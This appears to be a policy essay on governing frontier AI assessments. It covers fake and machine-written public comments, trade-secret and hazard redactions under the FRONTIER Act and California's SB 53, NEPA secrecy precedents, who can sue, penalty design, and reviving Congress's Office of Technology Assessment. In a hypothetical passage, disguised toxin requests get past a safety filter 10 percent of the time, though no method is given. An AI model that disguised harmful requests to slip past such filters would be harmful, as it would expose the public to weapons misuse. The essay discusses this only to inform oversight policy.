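Organised campaigns can produce this kind of volume by giving supporters a standard letter to send. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood* that the Environmental Protection Agency responded to such campaigns procedurally but not in substance, though they could not determine from their data how much the campaigns influenced its rules. Sending thousands of copies therefore looks like a poor way to change a decision, and it makes comments that contain new information harder to find.

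Software makes the problem worse by letting one person generate thousands or even millions of comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had generated. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health plan. They made up more than half of those submitted, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones.

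An AI comment process should therefore not count comments as votes. If a developer had to answer each distinct point once, however many people made it, nobody would gain by submitting copies. People could still use language models to generate hundreds of different points, so the developer would need to be allowed to answer unsupported claims briefly. The developer would probably use a model to sort the comments, and someone independent should check a sample in case inconvenient ones were left out.

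Comments on AI can also contain dangerous information. A researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards should be able to get an answer without posting it on a public website, so the process would need a private channel too.

### Two reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and keeping it secret protects the developer. Keeping an information hazard secret protects the public, because it is true information that could help someone cause harm if published. A developer may disclose its own trade secrets, but it has no right to accept the risk of publishing a hazard on everyone else's behalf.

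Suppose a risk assessment contains the following passage. Testers sent the model 500 requests for help with one stage of making a toxin. A filter blocked 450, and the other 50 got through because they were disguised in a particular way. The filter is a small model that the company trained by an unusual method, at a tenth of the normal cost.

The training method is a trade secret because a competitor could copy it, and the disguise is an information hazard because a poisoner could use it. A description of how the filter recognises dangerous requests might be both. The 10 percent failure rate is what most readers need to know, and it reveals neither a method nor a recipe. A developer could argue that publishing the figure encourages attackers to keep trying, but it also has a commercial reason to hide a poor result and could use a vague appeal to safety to do so.

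### What the FRONTIER Act would let developers hide

Section 4(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact the documents it must publish. It may do so to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. The developer must keep the redacted information for at least five years and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official.

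The term "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worryingly broad. It would cover the disguise in the example, but a company could argue that it also covers the 10 percent failure rate. Section 4(f) does not require redactions to be necessary. The bill is stricter about reports by independent verification organizations, the licensed outside assessors. Redactions to those reports may go only as far as "reasonably necessary", and if federal or participating state officials think one is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. Congress could easily apply the same test and review to the developer's own documents.

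The bill is also unclear about redactions to the annual compliance audit. One clause would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted copy, but section 4(f) seems to require that the Under Secretary get an unredacted one. If both clauses apply, the Attorney General, who could sue a developer for breaking these rules, might see less of the audit than the Commerce Department.

California's SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds, but has no separate ground for risk-prevention mechanisms. Developers may redact only what is necessary, and must publish a justification and keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to send the state an unredacted copy, so officials may have to start an investigation to find out what is missing. Risk assessments of models used internally are more secret. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, according to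 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries for the state.

New York adopted most of California's approach. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office the full model report. Any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards, but the office can compare it with the full report.

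Under all of these rules, the developer decides what to hide from the public before anyone else has a say. The practical argument for this is that its staff know best which details are dangerous, and dangerous information cannot be withdrawn once it is published. But the developer also benefits from hiding too much, and the risk of a later penalty does little to deter this if few people can tell that a redaction was unjustified.

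A developer can avoid redactions by leaving out of the document anything that would need redacting. Mehta and colleagues give an example from China, where companies must file descriptions of their algorithms with the government. Two scholars read part of the social media company Weibo's filing on its "hot search" ranking and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part contained. Rules on redactions therefore need to be accompanied by rules on what the full document must contain.

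### Secret projects under NEPA

American courts have considered how to review a project that the government cannot discuss. In the 1970s the US Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition stores at West Loch in Hawaii. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy's rules forbade it to confirm or deny that any were there. Local opponents wanted an impact statement that covered the risk of a nuclear accident, partly because three airfields were nearby. An appeals court told the Navy to publish a hypothetical impact statement, which would discuss the storage of nuclear weapons without admitting to it.

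In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a lower court's requirement that the Navy publish a "hypothetical" impact statement. It held that NEPA's duties to assess and to publish are "not necessarily coextensive". If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to consider the environmental consequences, and its department's rules could require an impact statement purely for internal use. But building a facility capable of storing nuclear weapons did not amount to proposing to store them there, and any such proposal was secret. Whether the Navy had complied with NEPA was therefore "beyond judicial scrutiny".

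The decision suggests a useful principle for AI, that a developer should have to assess a model even if the results are too dangerous to publish. It also shows that if even the model's existence is secret, nobody outside can tell whether the assessment happened. Two justices, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, found a partial remedy in the military's own rules, which called for putting classified material in annexes so that the public could read the rest. An AI developer could write its assessment that way from the start, instead of blacking out sentences at the end.

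A later case concerned a publicly known project. In 2001 a Californian power company applied to store used nuclear fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack, which it called too remote and speculative. It also argued that sensitive security questions did not belong in a public process. A local group sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the NRC in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The court accepted that the need for secrecy could change the procedure, but held that the NRC still had a duty to review environmental effects. The NRC also had to let the public submit information, even if it could not share its own.

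What followed shows how little that can amount to. In a 2007 assessment, the NRC concluded that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well below 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. It kept the attack scenarios secret. It ordered its staff to list the documents they had relied on and the legal ground for withholding each one, and the group could dispute those grounds. But the NRC refused to show the group the documents, even in a closed hearing, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The group therefore could not check its belief that the NRC had left out credible attacks.

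Other courts did not have to follow the 2006 ruling. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), the appeals court that covers New Jersey held that the NRC could extend a nuclear plant's licence by twenty years without considering an attack from the air. An AI statute should therefore expressly include deliberate misuse in the duty to assess, rather than leave the question to judges.

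### Three versions of one assessment

Separate versions for the public, a small group of cleared reviewers and the government would work better than a single redacted document. The table shows how this would apply to the toxin filter.

| Reader | What the reader gets | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | the number of requests, the 10 percent failure rate, a list of omissions with a reason for each | whether the company followed its own framework; how the result compares with other models and later events |
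| Cleared reviewers | also the design of the test and the filter, and the general type of disguise | whether the test was hard enough; whether the omissions were justified |
| Government | also the exact requests, the model's answers and the raw results | whether the other two versions match the evidence |

The public version misleads readers if the developer chose an easy test, because the low failure rate looks reassuring and readers cannot see that the test was easy. The list of omissions, modelled on the NRC's index, helps a little. If it labels each omission as a trade secret or a hazard, journalists can at least notice when a company claims hazards throughout the document.

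The reviewers could spot the easy test, but they might not be free to explain what was wrong with it. They should therefore have a right to publish a short verdict saying that the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, that it does not, or that they could not tell. They should also be able to say how many redactions they thought unjustified. Choosing reviewers is awkward because many people with the right expertise have worked for a developer or hope to. Trade secrets and dangerous information also require different reviewers. Someone who advises a competitor might safely read a weapons test but should not see the developer's training method.

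Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking the document, independently of the others, the risk of a leak is about 10 percent with ten readers and about 40 percent with fifty. A risk of that size may be tolerable for a trade secret, since a court can award the company damages. It is far too high for the details of a weapon, so the most dangerous annex should go to only a handful of people, even if dozens can read the rest.

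The government version is useless if nobody reads it, which is quite likely in an understaffed office. It also creates a new target for attackers, because one archive would hold the known weaknesses of every leading model. Officials could inspect the most dangerous files on the developer's premises instead of taking copies. The developer would give them a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that an inspector could later detect any change.

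Redactions should also expire. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Similarly, once a developer's filter reliably catches a disguise that used to get past it, the developer could have to reveal the disguise, unless it still works on other companies' models. Trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a fixed period of perhaps two years would often be enough. Instructions for making a toxin would stay redacted for as long as they worked.

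## Who can sue over an assessment

Private lawsuits are the main means of enforcing NEPA, although the statute does not mention them. If an agency ignores an important comment or leaves out an effect, opponents can ask a federal judge to send the decision back to the agency. The frontier AI laws now in force give outsiders no comparable right. Copying NEPA's wording into an AI statute would not create one, because NEPA suits rely on a different law and require a decision by a federal agency.

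### How NEPA reached the courts

Scholars still debate whether Congress expected judges to review compliance with NEPA, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). In a 1971 case about the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that judges could, and the Supreme Court's later cases have accepted this. NEPA suits rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people harmed by an agency's final decision ask a court to set it aside. The judge decides only whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself, not whether it was right.

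Private plaintiffs matter so much under NEPA because the defendant is the government. The Justice Department defends agencies in these cases, so it will not sue them over a poor impact statement.

A plaintiff must also have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the Sierra Club's suit over a ski resort that Disney planned but never built in Mineral King, a valley in California, because the club had claimed only a general interest in conservation. The club then amended its complaint to describe members who used the valley, and the case continued.

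A plaintiff who wins under NEPA gets no damages. The court usually sends the matter back to the agency (remand). It may also cancel the agency's approval (vacatur) or forbid work on the project, two remedies listed by the National Association of Environmental Professionals. Once the agency has written a better document, it can approve the same project again.

### How often agencies are sued, and how often they win

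Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects with full impact statements under NEPA, and found lawsuits over 28 percent of them. The rate across all NEPA reviews is far lower, with just over 100 suits a year against tens of thousands of reviews. In a passage reprinted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), they argue that this overall rate is a poor guide to infrastructure, because some 99 percent of the reviews are categorical exclusions.

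Agencies win most NEPA cases that reach appeals courts. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that these courts heard about 39 cases a year from 2013 to 2022 and that agencies won about 80 percent. The study comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants to streamline NEPA. NAEP counts only decisions in which an appeals court reviewed a NEPA document. It found 32 in 2025, against an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024, and agencies won 71 percent outright. Most plaintiffs are advocacy groups such as the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's summary of the Breakthrough study.

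The outcome of a lawsuit over an assessment can depend as much on the judge as on the assessment itself. The Environmental Law Institute examined 325 cases decided between 2001 and 2004. District judges appointed by Democratic presidents ruled for environmental plaintiffs just under 60 percent of the time, and Republican appointees ruled for them much less often.

Agencies may win so often because many of the suits are weak, or because the threat of a suit makes agencies more careful. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

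In the Breakthrough cases, an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental document and the end of the appeal. The delay to projects may have been shorter, because this figure includes the time before anyone sued, and work can continue during a suit unless something else stops it. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* calls the study's reliance on appeals decisions its "fatal weakness". The study leaves out cases that settled or ended in a trial court, which were probably shorter. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, expanded the analysis to more than 1,400 cases, including some from trial courts. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) found the follow-up better, but objected that its sweeping conclusions ignored the limitations it had acknowledged.

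### The Utah railway

*Seven County* was about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote an impact statement of over 3,600 pages before approving the line in December 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval, mainly because the statement had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast.

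The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in May 2025, though three justices agreed only with the result. Under Kavanaugh's opinion, courts in NEPA cases must now defer to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency need not assess the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, that might follow from the one it is approving. A flawed statement does not necessarily require a court to overturn a project's approval, unless there is reason to think a better statement might have led the agency to refuse.

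Kavanaugh blamed intrusive judges for long statements, delays and abandoned projects. According to the Cato Institute's article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger before this case either. The main change is therefore in how lower courts should behave.

The ruling on separate projects would be a serious problem for an AI law that borrowed NEPA's language. NEPA covers the effects of a "proposed action". If the action is releasing a model, a developer could argue that each product its customers build is a separate project, and leave those products out of the assessment. An AI statute would need to specify which uses by other people an assessment must cover.

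### When there is no agency decision to challenge

The APA applies to federal agencies, not to private companies. If a law only requires a developer to write and publish an assessment, there is no government decision for a dissatisfied reader to challenge in court. The reader could ask a regulator to act against the developer, but would have little recourse if the regulator refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that had not been approved for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

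The legal position changes if an agency has to approve the release. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the National Security Agency's recommendations could hold back a model, and a developer could probably challenge them under the Administrative Procedure Act. Outsiders might challenge a decision to allow the release, although much of the evidence would be classified. If the agency missed its deadline and the model went on sale by default, courts might again have no decision to review.

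Standing would also be harder to show than at Mineral King. A person who lives beside a proposed mine can argue that it threatens their own well, but an AI-assisted pandemic would threaten everyone, and federal judges tend to leave widely shared risks to elected politicians. Congress cannot remove this obstacle just by granting a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses recover damages for the false alerts. It held that a mistake in a file nobody else saw was not a concrete harm, even if it broke the law.

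Plaintiffs could argue that the missing information is itself their injury. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1998 for voters who wanted a lobbying group's financial records, but it is less secure after *TransUnion*. State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, and some grant standing more readily.

### Attorneys general, agencies and private plaintiffs

Most AI laws and bills give enforcement to public officials, who do not have to show that a violation injured them personally.

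| Law or bill | Who can enforce it | Maximum civil penalty | Can members of the public sue over an assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | state attorney general | $1 million per violation | no express right |
| New York's RAISE Act | state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | no |
| FRONTIER Act | US attorney general and participating state ones | $1 million per violation per day | no express right |
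| AI Civil Rights Act | Federal Trade Commission, states and individuals | not limited to public penalties, since individuals could seek damages | yes |

Under the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general could also seek an injunction to make a developer comply. State attorneys general would have to opt in and normally notify the federal government before suing. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. This avoids duplicate cases, but in theory a federal official friendly to a developer could file a weak suit and delay the states' cases for years.

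The independent verification organizations (IVOs) would help detect violations, which they could refer to federal and state prosecutors. The bill makes it very hard to sue an IVO. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from its wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the job if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but with this much protection, losing its licence is nearly the only penalty an IVO would face for careless work.

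The later sections of the bill create no private claim against developers. They let developers challenge a final emergency order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days of the filing. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only on grounds such as arbitrariness. The bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, so a person could probably still sue a developer for negligence, but only after being harmed. The plaintiff could not get the IVO reports held by the Commerce Department through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts them.

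Agency orders can work faster than lawsuits. An agency that could order a developer to supply a missing test result would not need to wait for a trial, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The weakness is that the same office decides whether to look for violations and whether to act on them.

The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, goes furthest towards private enforcement. It would require companies to have algorithms evaluated before using them for important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, and to assess their effects afterwards. People harmed by a violation could sue. The right to sue suits discrimination, since a rejected tenant has a personal injury and a reason to pursue it, but it is much less useful against a danger that has not yet injured anybody.

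### What a violation could cost

If a large developer released a model without the report that the FRONTIER Act requires and published the report 60 days later, each day would count as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty would be $60 million. SB 53 has no daily rule, so a California court would probably treat the same lapse as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $60 million in about 26 hours and $1 million in about 26 minutes.

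Anyone can see that a report is missing, but exposing a false statement may take a whistleblower. If a developer publishes a false report on time and puts the chance of anyone proving it false at one in ten, the expected penalty for 60 days falls to at most $6 million. A thin report that mentions every required subject incurs no penalty because it breaks no rule. Large daily penalties therefore give companies a strong reason to publish on time, but little reason to publish anything useful.

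Penalties can also grow with the number of people affected. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online, set the penalty for a negligent violation at $2,500 per affected child, or $2.5 billion if a million children were affected. This formula doesn't work well for catastrophic risk, because the purpose there is to act before there are victims to count.

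### When the company sues first

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued to block the children's law before it took effect. The law required companies to assess whether their services could harm children, including by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and to plan how to reduce those risks before children used the service. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment.

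Judge Milan Smith applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, because the law made companies express opinions on a controversial subject and act as censors for the state. California argued that the assessments were confidential, but Smith held that the First Amendment can protect a company from having to speak even if only the government hears it. He also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters.

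People immediately disagreed about how far the ruling reached. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that it would help invalidate assessment duties in AI laws. Goldman, a law professor, had filed a brief in the case. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Paves the Way for California Age Appropriate Design Code* (2024) warned that the reasoning could threaten the data protection assessments that many state privacy laws require. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the law, stressed the ruling's connection to harmful content in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC but Leaves the Rest* (2024).

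The narrower reading fits the opinion better. Smith wrote that making businesses report "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem", and called the worry about other assessment laws misguided. An assessment of whether a model can break into a computer network is mostly about what the model does. An assessment of misinformation or political persuasion would be far more open to challenge, because the developer would have to say which speech is harmful. An assessment of weapons advice falls between the two. The danger comes from what the model says, but few people would call instructions for a nerve agent merely disfavoured speech.

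Courts are much more lenient when a law compels commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". A filter's failure rate is a fact, but a developer's view that a model's remaining risk is acceptable is an opinion, and so is its explanation of why it rejected a safer alternative. This is a problem for supporters of impact statements, because the opinions and the comparison of alternatives are what the current state reports most lack. A careful legislature would put the required measurements and judgements in separate sections, so that the measurement requirements could survive if a court struck down the others.

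In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI later sued over Colorado's 2024 law, but the legislature repealed the law's assessment duty before a court ruled on it. A federal executive order of December 2025 also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to identify disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment.

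### Enforcing the duty without punishing candour

If only public officials can sue, the effect of an assessment duty depends on how far they choose to enforce it. They have limited staff and many other laws to enforce, and some will not want to sue a large employer or a political ally. California's case against OpenAI shows that an attorney general will sue a leading developer, but it followed a widely reported attack, and an assessment that omitted an important test would attract much less attention.

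Allowing private suits would mean more people looking for violations, but it would also encourage the defensive drafting seen under NEPA. Selbst's worry that liability would make companies less candid also has some basis. In a California case over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it had known of the danger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. It seems right that Ford had to answer for what it knew, but a cynical company could conclude from the case that it is safer not to run such tests.

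One way to limit private suits is to allow them only over failures that are easy to prove, such as a late or missing report. The Clean Water Act offers a model. It lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case, and any penalties go to the Treasury. Outsiders could instead challenge the quality of an AI assessment by petitioning the regulator, which would have to order a correction or explain within 30 days why none was needed. If the statute let courts review that answer, challengers would have an agency decision to contest, which a disclosure law otherwise doesn't give them.

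Filing deadlines should be short. People generally have six years to bring an APA suit, though Congress has cut this to 150 days for many highway projects. Lawmakers have considered a strict limit for NEPA suits generally, but *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research group Resources for the Future, notes that the trade-offs are unclear for renewable energy. For AI, even 150 days is long compared with how long a model stays in the lead, so 30 days from publication would be more sensible. The deadline should restart if a developer later reveals something it had hidden, because otherwise companies would gain by hiding information until the deadline passed.

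Safe harbours reward companies for doing the assessment. Under California's children's law, a company in substantial compliance with the assessment duties would have had 90 days to fix any other violation before the attorney general could sue. That delay is reasonable for a confusing privacy notice but would be reckless for stolen model weights, so a safe harbour for frontier developers should cover only paperwork and repairable faults. It should also apply only if the company carried out the safeguards it described, since otherwise a well-written document would be enough to qualify.

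The hardest choice is whether an injured person may use the assessment in court. Congress faced a similar problem with dangerous roads. Local governments had to identify hazards to get federal money for repairs, and feared that accident victims would use the lists against them, so Congress barred the use of such material in damages suits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The case was brought after a woman died at a Washington State intersection that the county had already sought money to improve. The rule protects information gathered for the safety programme, but not accident reports that the sheriff collected for his own purposes.

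An AI law could make a similar distinction by protecting a developer's written judgement that a model might be dangerous while leaving its raw test results and internal messages available to plaintiffs. Victims would lose some of their best evidence, since the judgement shows what the company knew. The law could limit that loss by withdrawing the protection from any developer that misled its regulator or failed to adopt a safeguard it had judged necessary in its own assessment.

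## A congressional assessment office and expert commissions

Congress has to decide what a duty to assess frontier models should be before anyone can enforce it, but it employs few people who know much about AI. Until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) helped members with such decisions. Some legislators want to revive it, while others prefer to strengthen the unit that took over part of its work. Congress has mostly set up temporary commissions and task forces instead.

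### What hearings and briefings leave out

In April 2026 a House subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable, described in the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One member worried that federal employees were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how a district could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". These were reasonable questions, but nobody at the roundtable had the job of spending several months researching the answers.

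In a 1963 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend its money. Congress has a similar problem with AI, because most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Lobbyists argue for the rules their clients want. Federal officials also know a good deal, but they answer to the president and usually defend the president's policy.

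OTA's staff had no client or policy to defend. Suppose a committee wanted to know who should be able to suspend a dangerous model. OTA could compare a cabinet secretary, a federal judge and an expert agency, estimate how many days each would take, and ask hospitals and banks what they would lose while the model was switched off. It would probably reconstruct the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It could also examine an option that no witness stood to gain by proposing.

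Congress can ask the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, for studies. After OTA closed, these requests rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, but they had fallen back by 2001–02. The studies take 18 months on average, and negotiating a contract can add six to nine months. The academies' committees also try to agree on one recommendation, whereas members of Congress often want to see the advantages and drawbacks of several options.

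### OTA's record

OTA was small for the amount it published. In its last years it had 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, published up to 50 reports and papers annually, and hired contractors for much of the specialist work. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, said in 1995 that 58 percent of the office's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A full study usually took 18 months to two years, because the staff had to define the question, collect evidence, consult outside experts and send the draft for peer review.

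OTA's most disputed forecast was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 background paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Three analysts who reviewed the paper at the request of OTA's director advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Carter's forecast has held up. More than forty years later, the United States can try to intercept a few long-range missiles but has nothing close to the shield Reagan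 described.

OTA did less well at forecasting mail volume. In a 1982 report on electronic mail, it expected the volume of American mail to peak before the end of the century as messages moved to computers, but volume kept growing until 2006. OTA was right that computers would replace letters, but economic growth increased the amount of advertising and bills sent by mail in the meantime. These two cases are not a representative sample of the some 750 documents OTA produced, but in both it understood the technology better than its timing or politics.

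### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in 1995 after promising to shrink the government, and OTA was an easy place to start. They argued mainly that its work overlapped with that of other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House spending bill, said that OTA had done a good job but that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save most of OTA by cutting its budget to $15 million and moving its staff into the Research Service. The final law gave OTA only enough money to close.

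The argument that OTA overlapped with GAO and the Research Service looks weak in hindsight. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. The Research Service mostly answers members' questions within hours, days or weeks, and Congress never told it to take on long assessments. Both could perhaps have replaced OTA, but for years Congress did not fund them to do so.

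Cost was not a strong reason either, since OTA took less than 1 percent of Congress's own budget, according to Duffany. The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. Robert Walker, a Republican former chair of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after members had decided.

Bias is the hardest complaint to judge. OTA had a bipartisan board, and the Heritage paper that attacked the missile study also praised OTA's quality control. But Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last year, so Republicans had some reason to see it as the other side's adviser. A revived office would likewise be accused of taking sides if it concluded that a popular AI model was dangerous or that a feared one was not. Being right would not necessarily protect the office, since Carter's paper was right and Republicans were still citing it as evidence of bias years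 later.

### Slow studies and fast models

If the lead changes every seven weeks, the rate Epoch AI gives, it would change about 11 times during an 18-month study. A study of AI hacking that began in May 2025 would have appeared in November 2026. The Claude Code and Hugging Face attacks both happened between those dates. The study's chapter on what models can do would have needed several rewrites.

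Congress's own slowness weakens this objection. If the Senate had ordered an 18-month study when it began a series of meetings on AI in September 2023, the study would have been ready by March 2025. Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models at the start of December 2026, so the study would have been ready in time to inform one.

Some questions also have stayed much the same since 2023, such as who should be able to suspend a model, who should pay for testing and how to keep reviewers independent. An office could write long studies of those questions and shorter documents on anything that depends on the latest models. OTA supplemented its full studies with background papers, testimony and briefings. GAO publishes two-page "Spotlights", including one on AI agents in September 2025.

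An assessment office for AI could also write a short memo after each serious incident. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, the office could have given every member four pages on what the companies had confirmed, which laws already applied and what each pending bill would have changed. Before a committee considered the Kill Switch bill, the office could also have warned members that it probably would not have covered the main model in the attack.

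But a memo written in a few days gets little or no peer review, so it is more likely to contain mistakes and harder to defend against charges of bias. Short memos also would not satisfy everyone. In OTA's early years, critics objected that it wrote too many short analyses, while later critics complained that it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

### Reviving OTA

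Congress could revive OTA by funding it, since the statute is still in force. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has led the attempts. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. Takano also introduced a bill to update OTA's duties and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill had 51 co-sponsors in 2019, including one Republican, then 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that. Support fell as interest in AI was rising, perhaps because GAO had begun doing more of OTA's former work.

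In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million. OTA spent about $33 million, in 2019 dollars, in its last full year. At the same cost per permanent employee, adjusted for inflation since 2019, $6 million would pay for about 20 people. They could produce a few good studies a year, but not the output that OTA's admirers remember. That would still be a reasonable start. Congress closed another small agency, the Administrative Conference of the United States, in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with a budget of $1.5 million, which had doubled by 2019.

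Restoring OTA's funding without other changes would bring back its old faults. Most members would again have to persuade a committee chair, the board or the director to start a study. The statute gives ordinary people no clear way to contribute. Richard Sclove, who reviewed OTA for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, recommended adding panels of laypeople, as several European parliaments have done. Such panels could be useful on subjects like AI tutors in schools, where experts have no special authority to decide what parents should accept.

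### Strengthening GAO's unit

GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 by expanding a group of 49 people, and planned to grow it to as many as 140. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments. The best argument for using GAO is that it already has the staff and offices that a revived OTA would lack. Critics reply that GAO is mainly an auditor and that its reports offer fewer policy options than OTA's did.

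The unit also depends on GAO's overall budget. A 2025 House Republican bill would have cut that budget by about half. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and curtail its investment in science and technology. The final law kept the budget roughly level, but members who are angry about an audit can still threaten funding for all of GAO's work, including its technology work.

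The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill published in July, would give the unit some protection by writing it into law for ten years, promising its staff "complete research independence" and giving it a separate line in GAO's budget request. Any member of Congress could ask for a study, a short memorandum or a briefing, including a classified one. The commission is a temporary body that advises Congress on biotechnology, but the draft covers technology in general and lists AI among the fields in which GAO may hire experts.

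The draft authorises $13.4 million a year. The commission's summary describes this as an appropriation, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. At OTA's old cost per employee, the money would pay for about 45 people, fewer than the team had when it started. An easier problem to fix is that the draft authorises money until "the date described in subsection (h)", when the date is actually in subsection (j).

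### A science adviser for Congress

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science and technology adviser, whose office would answer questions, arrange monthly briefings and help committees recruit technical staff. It addresses a different problem, that too few people in Congress may have time to read the advice it already gets. Harvard's Belfer Center has called Congress one of the most heavily advised bodies in the world, but the number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015.

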